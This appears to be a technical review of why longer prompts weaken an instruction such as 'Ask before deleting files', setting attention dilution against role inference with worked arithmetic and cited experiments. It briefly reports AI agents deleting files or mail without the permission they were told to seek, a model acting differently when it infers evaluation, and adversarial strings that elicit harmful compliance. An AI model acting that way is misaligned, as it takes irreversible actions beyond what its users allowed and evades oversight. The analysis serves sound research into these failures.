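# Telling context dilution apart from role inference when a prompt changes a language model's behavior

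## Two explanations for why a prompt changes behavior

A large language model generates text that continues its prompt, which can contain instructions, background, documents and the record of an earlier conversation. Adding text to a prompt often makes the model less likely to follow an instruction that was already there, even when the instruction itself hasn't changed. There are two main explanations. In *context dilution*, the instruction loses influence because other text in the prompt takes up attention or lengthens the input, regardless of what that text implies about the model's role. In *role inference*, the model uses the prompt as evidence about its own character and task, or about who wrote a passage, and its behavior follows from what it infers.

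In a hypothetical case, a software company runs a coding assistant whose standing instructions, a few hundred tokens long, include the sentence "Ask before deleting files." The assistant asks nearly every time. The company then extends the instructions to 6,000 tokens. The new text describes an autonomous release engineer who is responsible for each software release from start to finish, including clearing out old builds overnight and shipping on time. The sentence about deleting files remains unchanged near the top, but the assistant now asks less often.

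If dilution is the cause, the engineer's character doesn't matter. The instruction is a handful of words in a prompt that has grown from a few hundred words to thousands, some of them also about files and cleaning up, so it has less influence on what the assistant does next.

If role inference is the cause, length doesn't matter. People who fit the description delete stale builds without asking anyone, so a model that predicts what such a person would do will delete them too. The model may still take the instruction into account but apply it only to unusual deletions, not to the routine cleaning that makes up the job.

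### From tokens to an assistant

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for each token that could come next. Software draws one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the underlying task as answering which tokens are most likely to come next if the sequence comes from the same distribution as the public text of the internet.

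Most current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, that every layer reads and adds to. Activations are the numbers in these vectors and the model's other intermediate results. Attention is the part of a layer that moves information from one token to another. The model scores every earlier token for its relevance to the token it is processing, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The fraction of the weight that a stretch of text receives is its attention share. Since the total is fixed, one passage can gain share only if another loses it. Adding tokens to a prompt therefore takes share from the existing text, by an amount that depends on the new tokens' scores as well as their number. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) makes this a central point.

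Researchers can study and change activations directly in several ways. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property, such as the author of a passage, from the activations. Steering means adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs. In activation patching, a researcher copies activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another to see which activations account for a difference in behavior.

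A chat assistant receives its input as a single stream of tokens, with special tags marking where each contribution begins and ends. System text comes from the company that operates the assistant, user text from the person typing, assistant text from the model's own earlier turns, and tool text from outside sources such as web pages or the output of a command. The standing instructions in the invented case are system text. The tags also indicate rank. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that system prompts outrank user messages, and that the model should treat tool output as information, never as commands. Rank does not help the coding assistant, because the instruction and the description of the engineer are both in the system prompt and so have the same rank.

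Training gives the assistant its usual character in two stages. Pre-training on a vast body of text produces a model that can continue almost any document in the manner of almost any author. In post-training, developers give the model dialogues between a user and an assistant and reinforce the replies they prefer. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that post-training refines one character, the Assistant, among the many the model can already simulate. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) concludes that post-training only loosely tethers models to this character.

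### Kinds of dilution

Four separate processes go under the name of dilution, and evidence for one of them says little about the others.

Context dilution, the simpler explanation, attributes the change to the amount of added text. Each added token takes a little attention weight, so enough of them leave less for the instruction. Researchers test for dilution by adding neutral filler, which is text that should carry no information about the task or the role.

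*Competition* is dilution by text that resembles or contradicts the relevant text. If the company's new prompt contains the line "removes stale builds without waiting for approval", that line competes with "Ask before deleting files" far more directly than a paragraph on version numbers would. Liu separated competition from volume by holding the prompt's length fixed and varying its content. In a task where small models had to retrieve a value stored under a given name, neutral filler barely reduced most models' accuracy, while rival values for the same name eliminated most of it. The task tested only retrieval, in models of at most 3 billion parameters, so the result doesn't show that volume is harmless to instructions. It does mean that a token count alone is a poor measure of how much dilution to expect.

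Adding text after an instruction can also weaken it by moving it further from the model's answer, because models do not use all parts of their input equally well. The coding assistant's instruction is still at the top of the prompt, but thousands of extra tokens now separate it from the decision to delete a file.

The last process occurs when inputs differ from those the model was trained on. A prompt may be longer than most training texts, or may have unusual gaps in the numbers that mark each token's position. Liu produced such gaps by hiding filler from attention while leaving the position numbers unchanged. Accuracy on the retrieval task fell sharply in one model, although the same filler did no harm when the model could attend to it. Hidden filler cannot take any attention, so something else must have caused the drop, and Liu attributes it to the unfamiliar gaps. For a 6,000-token prompt,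 this process is the least likely cause of a change in behavior, since current models handle inputs many times longer.

### Kinds of role inference

Expressions such as "the model takes itself to be an engineer" are shorthand for saying that some state inside the model varies with the evidence in the prompt, and that the model's output varies with that state. They don't imply self-awareness or belief in the human sense. A *role cue* is any text in the prompt that gives evidence about the model's role or about who is speaking.

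Much of the evidence relates to the role the model infers for itself. The description of the release engineer is a strong role cue because it is pages long.

A model may also infer whose text it is reading. Tags are supposed to identify the speaker, but Ye and colleagues found that models can assign a passage to a speaker by its style, even when the tag names someone else. Suppose the 6,000 tokens include a first-person work log with the entry "Removed the old builds, no need to check with anyone." The model might treat the log as a sample document and learn something about release engineers from it. But if it treats the log as its own earlier reasoning, it has in effect already decided not to check with anyone.

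A prompt can also change what situation the model infers it is in, while the character stays the same. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained Llama Nemotron on documents stating that it adds type hints (optional labels in Python code) only when it is being evaluated. The model then added type hints when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated. In the invented case, a prompt that mentions overnight releases implies that nobody is awake to answer questions, and even a cautious engineer asks fewer questions in that situation.

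Competition and role inference are hard to tell apart when the same line could cause both. The line "removes stale builds without waiting for approval" contradicts the instruction and also describes the person the model is to play. If an experimenter adds it and the model asks for permission less often, the result shows very little about which of the two caused the change.

### Where the two ideas come from

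The semantic idea grew out of attempts to explain in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. According to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) was the first paper to interpret this ability as Bayesian inference. To continue a document coherently, a model has to infer what kind of document it is. For example, short biographies tend to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A prompt that lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" allows the same inference, and the model completes "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". Xie and colleagues proved that this works under idealized conditions and reproduced it in small models trained on synthetic text. In those models, the ability depended on the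 training documents having hidden concepts behind them, like the biography format in this example.

Those concepts were topics and formats. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) instead argues that a model predicting the next word can infer properties of the agent likely to have written the text so far, and that these properties shape what the model writes next. Andreas demonstrated this with a toy encyclopedia written by three types of author. One type believed one set of propositions, another believed a different set, and the third believed both. He generated 10,000 articles, each by a single author, and trained a small network on them without author labels. A probe on the network's state at the fifth token of an article identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. When he set the network's initial state to the average for one type, it produced that type's propositions 89%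 of the time.

The second result matters more because it shows that the inferred author affected the network's output, and was not just readable from its internal state. The network was an LSTM, an older design that carries a state forward from token to token without softmax attention, so inferring an author does not depend on passages competing for a share of attention. Andreas cautioned that real models "do not infer agent states so cleanly".

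Shanahan and colleagues applied this idea to dialogue. They compared the opening prompt to a short character sketch in a script, with the model continuing the part. The conversation that follows extends or overwrites the sketch, and the role changes with it. They also argued that the model keeps a range of characters in play that are consistent with the text so far, and never commits to one. Theirs is a description of behavior, and they took no position on whether anything inside the model represents these characters. Marks and colleagues credit both papers and add evidence from inside models, though they remain unsure how complete the explanation is.

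The mechanical idea comes from experiments on distraction and long inputs. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) took 100 school mathematics problems that models of the time could solve and added one irrelevant sentence to each, such as a remark about someone's shoe size. No model could still solve more than 18% of the problems it had solved before under every variant of the added sentence. Whether the sentence shared names with the problem affected the results, but the size of the numbers in it made no notable difference. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a benchmark with finer control over the distracting material and found that models were still significantly sensitive to it.

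One sentence is far too short to dilute the context by volume, so if the explanation is mechanical, it looks like competition. The explanation could also be semantic. Nearly every sentence in a school problem matters, so a sentence's presence is evidence that the solution needs it. Shi and colleagues found that accuracy improved when they told the model it could ignore irrelevant information. This result fits the semantic explanation, but it would fit equally well if the instruction simply helped the model filter.

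Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) drew attention to the effects of length and position in *Lost in the Middle*. They gave models a question along with 10, 20 or 30 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. Accuracy was highest when the document came first or last and lower when it came in between. In the worst positions, GPT-3.5-Turbo, then a leading commercial model, scored below the 56.1% it achieved with no documents. Position had fairly little effect on models with an encoder, a separate component for reading the input, up to the input lengths used in their training. Beyond those lengths, their accuracy also dropped when the answer was in the middle.

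The curve has not held up everywhere. *HELMET* (2024), a benchmark for long inputs, extended the test to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally favor the most recent text. On long inputs, models often found facts in the middle more reliably than facts at the beginning, which could mean that they also neglect instructions at the top of a prompt. But both studies measured only whether models could find a fact, so it is an assumption that the results also apply to obeying a standing instruction.

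### Why the cause matters

The right fix depends on the explanation. If the instruction is diluted, the company can shorten the prompt, move the instruction closer to the point where the model must act on it, or repeat it. Liu and colleagues got nearly perfect retrieval of stored values by placing the query both before and after the data, but this barely helped when the model had to answer questions from documents. If statements in the prompt compete, Liu recommends removing the conflicting ones before addressing the prompt's length.

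If role inference is the cause, the company has to change what the prompt implies. It could add that this release engineer confirms every deletion with the owner of the files, even though this makes the prompt longer. The nearest precedent comes from training. Marks and colleagues discuss models that became broadly malicious after developers trained them to write insecure code. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the prompts explicitly requested insecure code. Marks and colleagues interpret this to mean that writing insecure code on request is not evidence of malice.

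A fix aimed at the wrong cause can fail. Cutting a description from 6,000 tokens to 600 may still leave the model inferring that it is an autonomous release engineer, and rewriting the character does little if the problem is an instruction the model barely attends to. A successful fix doesn't identify the cause either, because the same change can affect both attention and the inferred role. Repeating an instruction raises its share of attention, but also suggests that whoever wrote the prompt cares about it. Shortening a prompt usually removes role cues along with the tokens.

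Some failures have neither cause. Willison quoted the account of Summer Yue, who had told an email agent to suggest deletions and "don't action until I tell you to". Her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which condenses earlier text to make room, and the instruction was lost. The agent went on deleting mail. Neither attention nor character is needed to explain a failure when the instruction is missing from the prompt, so the first thing to check is whether it is still there. Marks and colleagues point to another exception. Researchers using automated search have found short strings of near-gibberish that make models comply with harmful requests, though the strings suggest no particular character.

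Dilution and role inference can often operate at once, and dilution can affect which role the model infers. A model can infer a role only from text it attends to, so a long addition to the prompt may dilute both the instruction to ask and the original cues for a careful assistant. That would leave the release engineer as the character best supported by the prompt.

Nakatsu and Wang (2026), in *Decoupling Logic from Persona*, report a case where context dilution and role inference are hard to separate. They asked small models to give sound advice while speaking as a fictional character, and lengthened the prompt with conversation history, a rambling user message and samples of the character's speech. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the prompt grew from 242 to 1,203 tokens, and the score for the logic of the advice fell from 0.67 to 0.15, the lowest possible. Most of that fall came from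 answers that lacked the required format, but scores on the raw text also dropped, from 0.78 to 0.38. In one conversation history, the assistant excitedly tolerated an energy drink when the correct advice was to forbid caffeine. That passage lengthens the prompt, contradicts the right answer and portrays a permissive assistant. Nakatsu and Wang were testing a system that keeps reasoning and character in separate prompts, and their comparison cannot show how much each of these three factors lowered the score.

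## What each explanation predicts

Dilution and role inference each have a simple mathematical form, and they predict different effects from adding text to a prompt. Added text always dilutes the instruction by taking some attention from it, but it changes the inferred role only if it is more likely under one role than under another.

### The arithmetic of dilution

Each attention layer contains several heads, which score the earlier tokens independently of one another. For a single head, the attention share of an instruction is

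$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{instruction}} e^{s_i}}{\sum_{\text{all } j} e^{s_j}}$$

where $s_j$ is the head's score for token $j$. Only the gaps between scores matter, because raising every score by the same amount multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally.

Suppose each token in a 50-token instruction has an attention score 4 points above that of a neutral filler token. If each filler token contributes 1 to the softmax denominator, each instruction token contributes $e^4$, or about 55, and the whole instruction contributes about 2,730. The instruction's share of attention is then 2,730/3,730, or 73%, with 1,000 filler tokens. It falls to 21% with 10,000 filler tokens and 2.7% with 100,000, even though the instruction's scores don't change.

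Text that contradicts the instruction draws far more attention away from it than filler does. Fifty contradictory tokens with attention scores as high as the instruction's take as much attention as 2,730 filler tokens. Adding them to the prompt that already has 1,000 filler tokens cuts the instruction's share of attention from 73% to 42%.

The 4-point gap is only an assumption. *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) measured such gaps in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, on the 1–2% of heads that retrieve relevant information. The passage that answered a question scored about 7 to 10 points above repeated filler sentences, but only 2 to 3 points above passages on the same topic that lacked the answer. With a gap of 8 points, the 50-token instruction would keep 60% of the attention even against 100,000 filler tokens, which fits Liu's finding that neutral filler barely harms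 retrieval. But the gap for a standing instruction could well be smaller, because nothing about an old build points to a sentence at the top of the prompt as directly as a question points to its answer.

The formula also predicts that the first few competing on-topic sentences will cause most of the decline. Gao and colleagues found that a token from an on-topic passage receives on average about 340 times as much attention as a filler token. When such passages make up a tenth of the surrounding text, they already receive about 97% of the attention that goes to that text.

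Attention share alone doesn't predict how often the coding assistant will ask before deleting, because behavior need not change in proportion to it. In one of Liu's models, performance hardly suffered until the share had fallen to about 0.35, then dropped steeply. A gradual loss of attention can therefore produce a sudden change in behavior that looks like a change of character.

Dilution by volume, however, can only remove the instruction's influence, so at worst the assistant should behave as if the instruction were missing. If the assistant asks 30% of the time when the company deletes the instruction, neutral filler shouldn't push the rate much below 30%, though a rival statement or a new role could.

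### Whether attention must spread out

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, studied a task in which a transformer has to say whether a string of zeros and ones begins with a one. They built a network by hand that scores the first symbol $c$ points above the rest. In a string of about $n$ symbols, the first symbol's weight is then

$$\frac{e^c}{e^c + n - 1}$$

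which shrinks as the string grows. The network still got every answer right on strings of up to 1,000 symbols, but with confidence that fell toward that of a coin flip. Networks that learned the task from examples did worse. After training on strings of 10 symbols, they did hardly better than chance on strings of 1,000. Training had made the gap large enough for short strings only.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved more generally that if a head's scores all lie within a range of width $\delta$, no token's weight can exceed $e^\delta/n$. In a transformer with a finite vocabulary and continuous layers, the scores lie within a fixed range, so every token's weight must approach zero as the input grows. They also trained a small network to pick the largest item from sets of up to 16. It was right 98.6% of the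 time on 16 items, 53.8% on 1,024 and 12.4% on 16,384.

The theorem describes what eventually happens as a prompt grows, but the effect can require a very long prompt. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, Veličković and colleagues found that the score ranges of heads in Gemma 2B, a small Google model, averaged 5.7 and reached 14.8. In a head with the average range, a single token can receive at most 0.3% of the attention in a 100,000-token prompt. For a head with a range of 14.8, the theorem doesn't limit a token's share of attention until the prompt exceeds 2.6 million tokens. A few heads could therefore keep attending strongly to an instruction in almost any realistic prompt without contradicting the theorem.

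Developers can also counteract the spreading. Chiang and Cholak multiplied all scores by $\log n$, which turns $e^c$ into $n^c$. With $c = 1$, the first symbol keeps just over half of the weight at any length. In machine translation, this scaling helped only when the test sentences were longer than the training sentences. In *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) derived $\log n$ as the critical amount of scaling in a simplified model, and used the result to justify the scaling in Alibaba's Qwen models and in YaRN, a method for extending the length of input a model can handle. So some models in use already offset part of the dilution. In *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, Hayase and Karakida (2026) proved that how much scaling a head needs depends on how many competitors score close to the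 top. Scaling is also hard to add after training. When Gao and colleagues sharpened attention in an already trained Llama model, its accuracy fell.

Small scoring errors also cause some failures on large inputs. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) repeats the largest-item task but gives all the weight to the top-scoring item, so that attention cannot spread. The networks were still right on only 36.3% of sets of 4,096 items. Their scoring errors did no harm among 16 items but exceeded the differences among thousands of closely ranked ones.

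A longer prompt also makes it more likely that some competing text will score unusually high by chance. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, modeled one decisive item among $N$ competitors with random, normally distributed scores. To keep accuracy high, the decisive item's lead has to grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations. By that rule, the lead must rise from about 3.7 to 4.8 standard deviations as competitors increase from 1,000 to 100,000. $N$ counts only text with a real chance of matching the decisive item's score, which excludes most neutral filler but would include many lines about builds and cleanup. Park (2026), in *Beyond Multiplicity Correction*, showed that this risk is separate from the effect of volume. Correcting scores for the number of similar competitors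 removes the effect of their volume, but any one of them can still score unusually high.

### Roles as competing hypotheses

For role inference, let $R$ be the hypothesis that the model is playing the release engineer, $C$ the hypothesis that it is playing the careful assistant, and $x$ the prompt. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each role after the prompt:

$$P(R \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid R)\,P(R)}{P(x)}, \qquad P(C \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid C)\,P(C)}{P(x)}$$

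Dividing the first equation by the second cancels $P(x)$, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log\frac{P(R \mid x)}{P(C \mid x)} = \log\frac{P(R)}{P(C)} + \log\frac{P(x \mid R)}{P(x \mid C)}$$

The left side is the log posterior odds. The first term on the right is the log prior odds, which come from training and measure how much the model favors one role over the other before the prompt is given. The second is the log likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the prompt fits one role than the other. If these are the only two roles, log odds of $L$ correspond to a probability of $1/(1+e^{-L})$.

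Suppose the log prior odds are −4, so the engineer starts with a probability of 1.8%. The company adds a description that is about 400 times as likely under the engineer as under the assistant. This raises the log odds by 6, to +2, and the probability to 88%. Neutral text is equally likely under both roles, so it adds 0 to the log odds. The probability stays at 88% however much neutral text follows, whereas in the earlier example the instruction's share fell from 73% to 2.7%.

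The model's behavior is an average over the roles, weighted by the probability of each. If the engineer deletes files without asking 90% of the time and the assistant does so 5% of the time, the description raises the model's overall rate from about 7% to 80%.

### The belief dynamics model

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) fitted this kind of equation to real models in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They showed Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant answered as a particular persona would, then asked it a new question. Their five datasets covered psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each contained 1,000 questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?" The persona would say yes to half of the statements and no to the other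 half, so a model could not match the persona by always saying yes.

The belief dynamics model has three terms:

$$\text{log posterior odds} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha} + a\,m$$

Here $b$ is the log prior odds of the persona and $N$ is the number of examples. The constant $\gamma$ sets how strong the evidence is, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly further examples lose value. In the last term, $m$ is the strength of steering along the persona direction and $a$ is the model's sensitivity to it.

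If every example counted fully as independent evidence, the log likelihood ratio would grow in proportion to $N$. Earlier experiments found diminishing returns that follow a power law, so Bigelow and colleagues multiplied $N$ by the discount $N^{-\alpha}$ to get $N^{1-\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, 16 examples count as much as 4 undiscounted ones.

With log prior odds of −4, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the persona has a probability of 12% after four examples, 50% after 16 and 88% after 36. Steering enters the equation as a shift in the prior because it adds the same amount to the log odds whatever the prompt contains. In this example, steering that adds 2 to the log odds would reduce the number of examples needed for even odds from 16 to 4.

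Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four constants separately for each dataset, then predicted the results at steering strengths they had left out of the fit. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98. It was 0.97 or 0.98 for versions of Qwen, Gemma and a 70-billion-parameter Llama, which took on the personas after only a few examples. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) had already used a related law to predict when examples would bring back behavior that post-training had suppressed. Post-training may have lowered the persona's prior probability without removing the persona, so enough evidence can still revive it.

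The high correlation is not specific evidence for roles. The equation also fitted a task with no persona, in which the examples swapped the labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences, with a correlation of 0.96, so it describes learning from examples in general. The held-out results used new steering strengths but the same personas and kinds of example, and the equation breaks down at large steering strengths, where the answers approach chance. Bigelow and colleagues also fitted average behavior over many prompts, and compared a persona only with its absence. The equation can't be used to calculate in advance how much evidence a description of a release engineer provides.

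### Where the predictions differ

The table gives the pure form of each prediction for an instruction such as "Ask before deleting files."

| Change to the prompt | If dilution is the cause | If role inference is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Add neutral filler | Compliance falls as filler grows, at worst to its level without the instruction | No change |
| Add a short, strong role cue | Almost no change, unless the cue competes with the instruction | A large change |
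| Paraphrase the added text, keeping its meaning and length | The same loss from volume, but less competition if the new words resemble the instruction less | The same effect as before |
| Repeat the instruction | Compliance recovers as the instruction's share rises | Little change, since a copy adds almost no evidence |
| Reverse the direction of the cue | Compliance still falls, by about as much | Compliance rises instead of falling |
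| Test behaviors the prompt never mentions | They stay as they were | They shift to match the role |

Reversing the cue is the most informative change, because the two explanations predict effects in opposite directions. However, "Never removes a build without approval" reverses the engineer's character but also restates the instruction, so compliance could rise for either reason. A better pair of cues would not mention files or permission, and would describe one engineer who is proud of never delaying a release and another who is proud of never having to undo one.

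A short cue that also contradicts the instruction, such as "removes stale builds without waiting for approval", has a similar problem, because even a few competing tokens can take a lot of attention. A paraphrase helps only if it avoids the instruction's subject as well as its vocabulary, because attention scores can also reflect meaning.

Checking whether other behaviors change too avoids much of this difficulty. Suppose the longer prompt also makes the assistant skip optional tests and write terser messages, though nothing in it mentions either. A weakened instruction about deleting files would not cause those changes, but a model that had inferred the role of a hurried release engineer might well make both. Dilution could still change several behaviors if it weakened other instructions at the same time, so the behaviors to test are ones that no instruction covers.

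Repeating an instruction separates the explanations less well than it seems to. In the earlier example with 10,000 filler tokens, a second copy of the instruction raises its share of attention from 21% to 35%, and ten copies raise it to 73%. But more attention may not bring more compliance. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, followed a question with as many as 1,000 copies of a statement asserting one answer. They proved that, in an idealized transformer with no limit on input length, the model's internal state settles toward a limit that depends on the question, so the copies change some answers but never others, however many there are. In six models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, estimates of this limit correctly predicted, about 80% to 86% of the time on average, whether the answer would change.

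Hu and colleagues conclude that identical assertions do not accumulate as evidence, and Bayes' rule implies the same for exact copies. Their proof, however, relies on how attention averages over repeated text and does not involve roles. If repeating an instruction fails to restore compliance, the cause could be either a role that the copies don't change or an attention effect that has already leveled off.

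### Why the two accounts overlap

Dilution can weaken role cues as well as instructions, and the figure of 88% holds only if the engineer's description keeps its full weight however long the prompt becomes. If later filler halved that weight from +6 to +3, the log odds would be −1 and the probability of the engineer would fall to 27%. Filler could then make the assistant ask more often if the description had been suppressing the instruction, or less often if the instruction lost more weight than the description. A change after adding neutral filler therefore shows that length matters, but not whether it affected the instruction or the role.

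Examples cause a different confusion, because each new one adds both tokens and evidence. Suppose $N$ examples each receive total attention weight $w$ and an instruction receives $W$. The ratio of attention on the examples to attention on the instruction is $Nw/W$, and its logarithm is $\log N + \log(w/W)$. If the model followed each text with a probability proportional to its share of attention, compliance with the examples would follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against $\log N$. Over a limited range, the term $N^{1-\alpha}$ can produce a very similar curve when its exponent is small. Separating the two explanations requires a crossed design, which varies the number of tokens and the amount of evidence independently.

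Attention share does not fully explain how models answer the persona datasets. The models had to choose the persona's answer to a statement they had not seen, and that answer was no as often as yes. To do so, they had to extract something general from the examples, whether a character or just a rule for answering, and the amount of text alone does not provide that.

The curve alone does not show that the model represents and updates beliefs about its role. Many internal processes could produce the same curve, and Xie and colleagues' proof for idealized data does not extend to arbitrary natural-language prompts, as *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out. There is also direct evidence against exact Bayesian updating. When the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian learner cannot expect its predictions to drift in a particular direction as data arrive, because it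 would already have adjusted for any drift it expected. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024), Falck, Wang and Holmes found violations of this condition in language models and uncertainty that did not shrink as Bayesian learning requires. They concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

Role inference is compatible with that result, because it requires only a state that moves in the right direction with the evidence and then affects behavior. The discount in the belief dynamics model already departs from ideal updating on independent examples. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) proposed a practical test of whether a single degree of belief inferred from a model's answers predicts its answers to new prompts. By this test, they found it useful to describe highly capable models as having beliefs. But this evidence is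 also behavioral, and reveals little about what happens inside the model.

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied how a model internally represents a very simple quantity, the average of a normal distribution. They gave the 1-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 long lists of numbers drawn from the distribution. The model's predictions came to match the distribution, and probes could read the inferred average from its activations, with an accuracy of 0.99 at a late layer. When the average jumped from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers, the predictions quickly moved to the new average, even though the old numbers still far outnumbered the new ones. This shift is hard to explain by volume alone, though a preference for recent text would help explain it.

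The same experiment complicates the idea that steering only shifts a prior. The activations for different averages lay along a curve, and when Sarfati and colleagues steered in a straight line from 300 toward 700, the predictions also became much more spread out. Even a clear internal representation may not control behavior. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) cites several studies in which a model's activations tracked beliefs while its behavior remained brittle, and others in which the model did not necessarily use information that a probe could read. Evidence for role inference therefore has to include an intervention on the inferred role that changes the model's behavior.

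## Experiments that add length without adding role cues

The simplest test of dilution is to add neutral filler to a prompt and change nothing else. Most experiments of this kind measure whether a model can still find a fact or solve a problem, not whether it obeys an instruction. Even for those tasks, the results conflict on whether length alone is harmful.

### Losses despite perfect recitation

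A model can fail on a long input because it doesn't retrieve the relevant passage. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to rule out that cause. They split each problem into evidence, which held the necessary facts, and a question. They put the evidence at the start of the prompt, where models retrieve text most easily, and the question at the end, with filler from Paul Graham's essays in between. In one task, the evidence gave the values of 50 variables and the model had to add three of them. The other tasks were school mathematics, coding and MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice knowledge questions.

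In a separate run, Du and colleagues asked the model to recite the evidence and the question, and counted any deviation as a failure. With the inputs extended to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU items perfectly, about as many as in the short versions, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%. On the variable sums, most of the drop in accuracy occurred by about 7,000 tokens. At that length, Llama's accuracy was 59 points below its baseline of 96%, while its recitation score had dropped only 8 points.

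Essays might distract a model, so Du and colleagues repeated the test with whitespace. At 30,000 spaces, scores for Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model still fell by at least 7% on every task. In one example with 25,000 spaces, a model correctly calculated that a variable equaled 100, but three steps later generated a statement that it did not have the value. Scores still fell by up to 20% when the evidence was next to the question and all the whitespace came before both.

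Finally, Du and colleagues masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it. With 30,000 masked tokens, performance fell by between 7.9 points (Mistral on coding) and 50 points (Llama on coding and on the variable sums). They concluded that length alone hurts performance, even with perfect retrieval and no distraction.

Perfect recitation shows only that a model can copy the evidence when asked. The model may still have used the evidence poorly in the runs where it solved the problems without being asked to recite it. When Du and colleagues had Mistral recite the evidence first and then solve the problem from the recitation alone, its accuracy on school mathematics with 26,000 tokens of filler rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. A coding assistant might similarly quote "Ask before deleting files" on request and still delete files without asking, so quoting an instruction is weak evidence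 that it still controls the model's behavior.

### Visible filler and masked filler

The loss in the masked experiment could come from the unfamiliar gaps in position that masking leaves, even though the result seems to be the purest evidence that length does harm. Most current models encode position by rotating each token's vectors through an angle that depends on its position number, so attention scores depend on how far apart two tokens are. In ordinary text, when a token is 30,000 positions back, all the tokens in between are visible. When an experimenter masks the filler, the question's tokens can attend to each other and to the distant evidence, but to nothing in between.

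To test whether the gap between the evidence and the question itself hurts performance, Liu compared masked filler with the same filler left visible. Each prompt contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for the code. Liu compared a short prompt with three long prompts of equal length that had this sentence in the same place. The first long prompt added random numbers, random words or a repeated sentence. The second added the same filler but masked it, and the third added statements giving codes for various nouns.

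With neutral filler left visible, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 retrieved the code 96% to 100% of the time at every length up to 32,000 tokens. Masking the same filler lowered accuracy by 46 percentage points at 32,000 tokens. Competing statements cut accuracy to between 11% and 21% at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Three of the other four models also stayed accurate with neutral filler up to 4,000 tokens, but OLMo-2-1B fell to 91% at about 2,000.

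Nearly all the harm from competition came from direct contradictions. In prompts of up to about 2,000 tokens, accuracy was 97% to 100% when no other statement gave a code for the river, and 25% to 52% when at least one did. Extra statements about other nouns made almost no difference, even though they had the same form as the evidence.

A prompt with two codes for the river doesn't indicate which is correct, so even a perfect reader would have to guess. At 32,000 tokens, the competing prompts contained about 50 rival codes on average, so a random guess would be right about 2% of the time. Part of the collapse therefore occurs because the question is unanswerable, and would occur however much attention the original sentence received. Contradictory instructions also force the model to choose, though the rest of the prompt may give it some reason to prefer one of them.

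Liu's measurements of attention support the idea that competition works by taking attention away from the evidence. Liu selected the eight heads that attended most to the evidence in the short prompt, then recorded the evidence's share of attention in those heads on every trial. Across 126,473 trials in five models, a logarithmic measure of this share explained 35% to 58% of the variance in loss, depending on the model, while the logarithm of the prompt's length explained only 2% to 8%. Adding the number of rival codes to the attention measure improved the prediction very little.

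In prompts without a rival code, however, attention explained only 2% to 10% of the variance in the small losses that remained. The measure detects the effect of contradictions well but is a poor predictor of other losses. Liu also never changed the attention to test whether doing so affected performance, so lower attention to the right code may be a result of the model settling on the wrong one for some other reason. The results come only from small models and one retrieval task.

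Liu also reproduced the drop in MMLU scores that Du and colleagues had found with masked tokens. With 30,000 masked tokens, a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen lost 11 to 18 points. In a smaller test of several kinds of filler at about 4,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with visible neutral text, 53.9% with the text masked and 36.0% with whitespace. Whitespace caused no such large drop at about 2,000 tokens.

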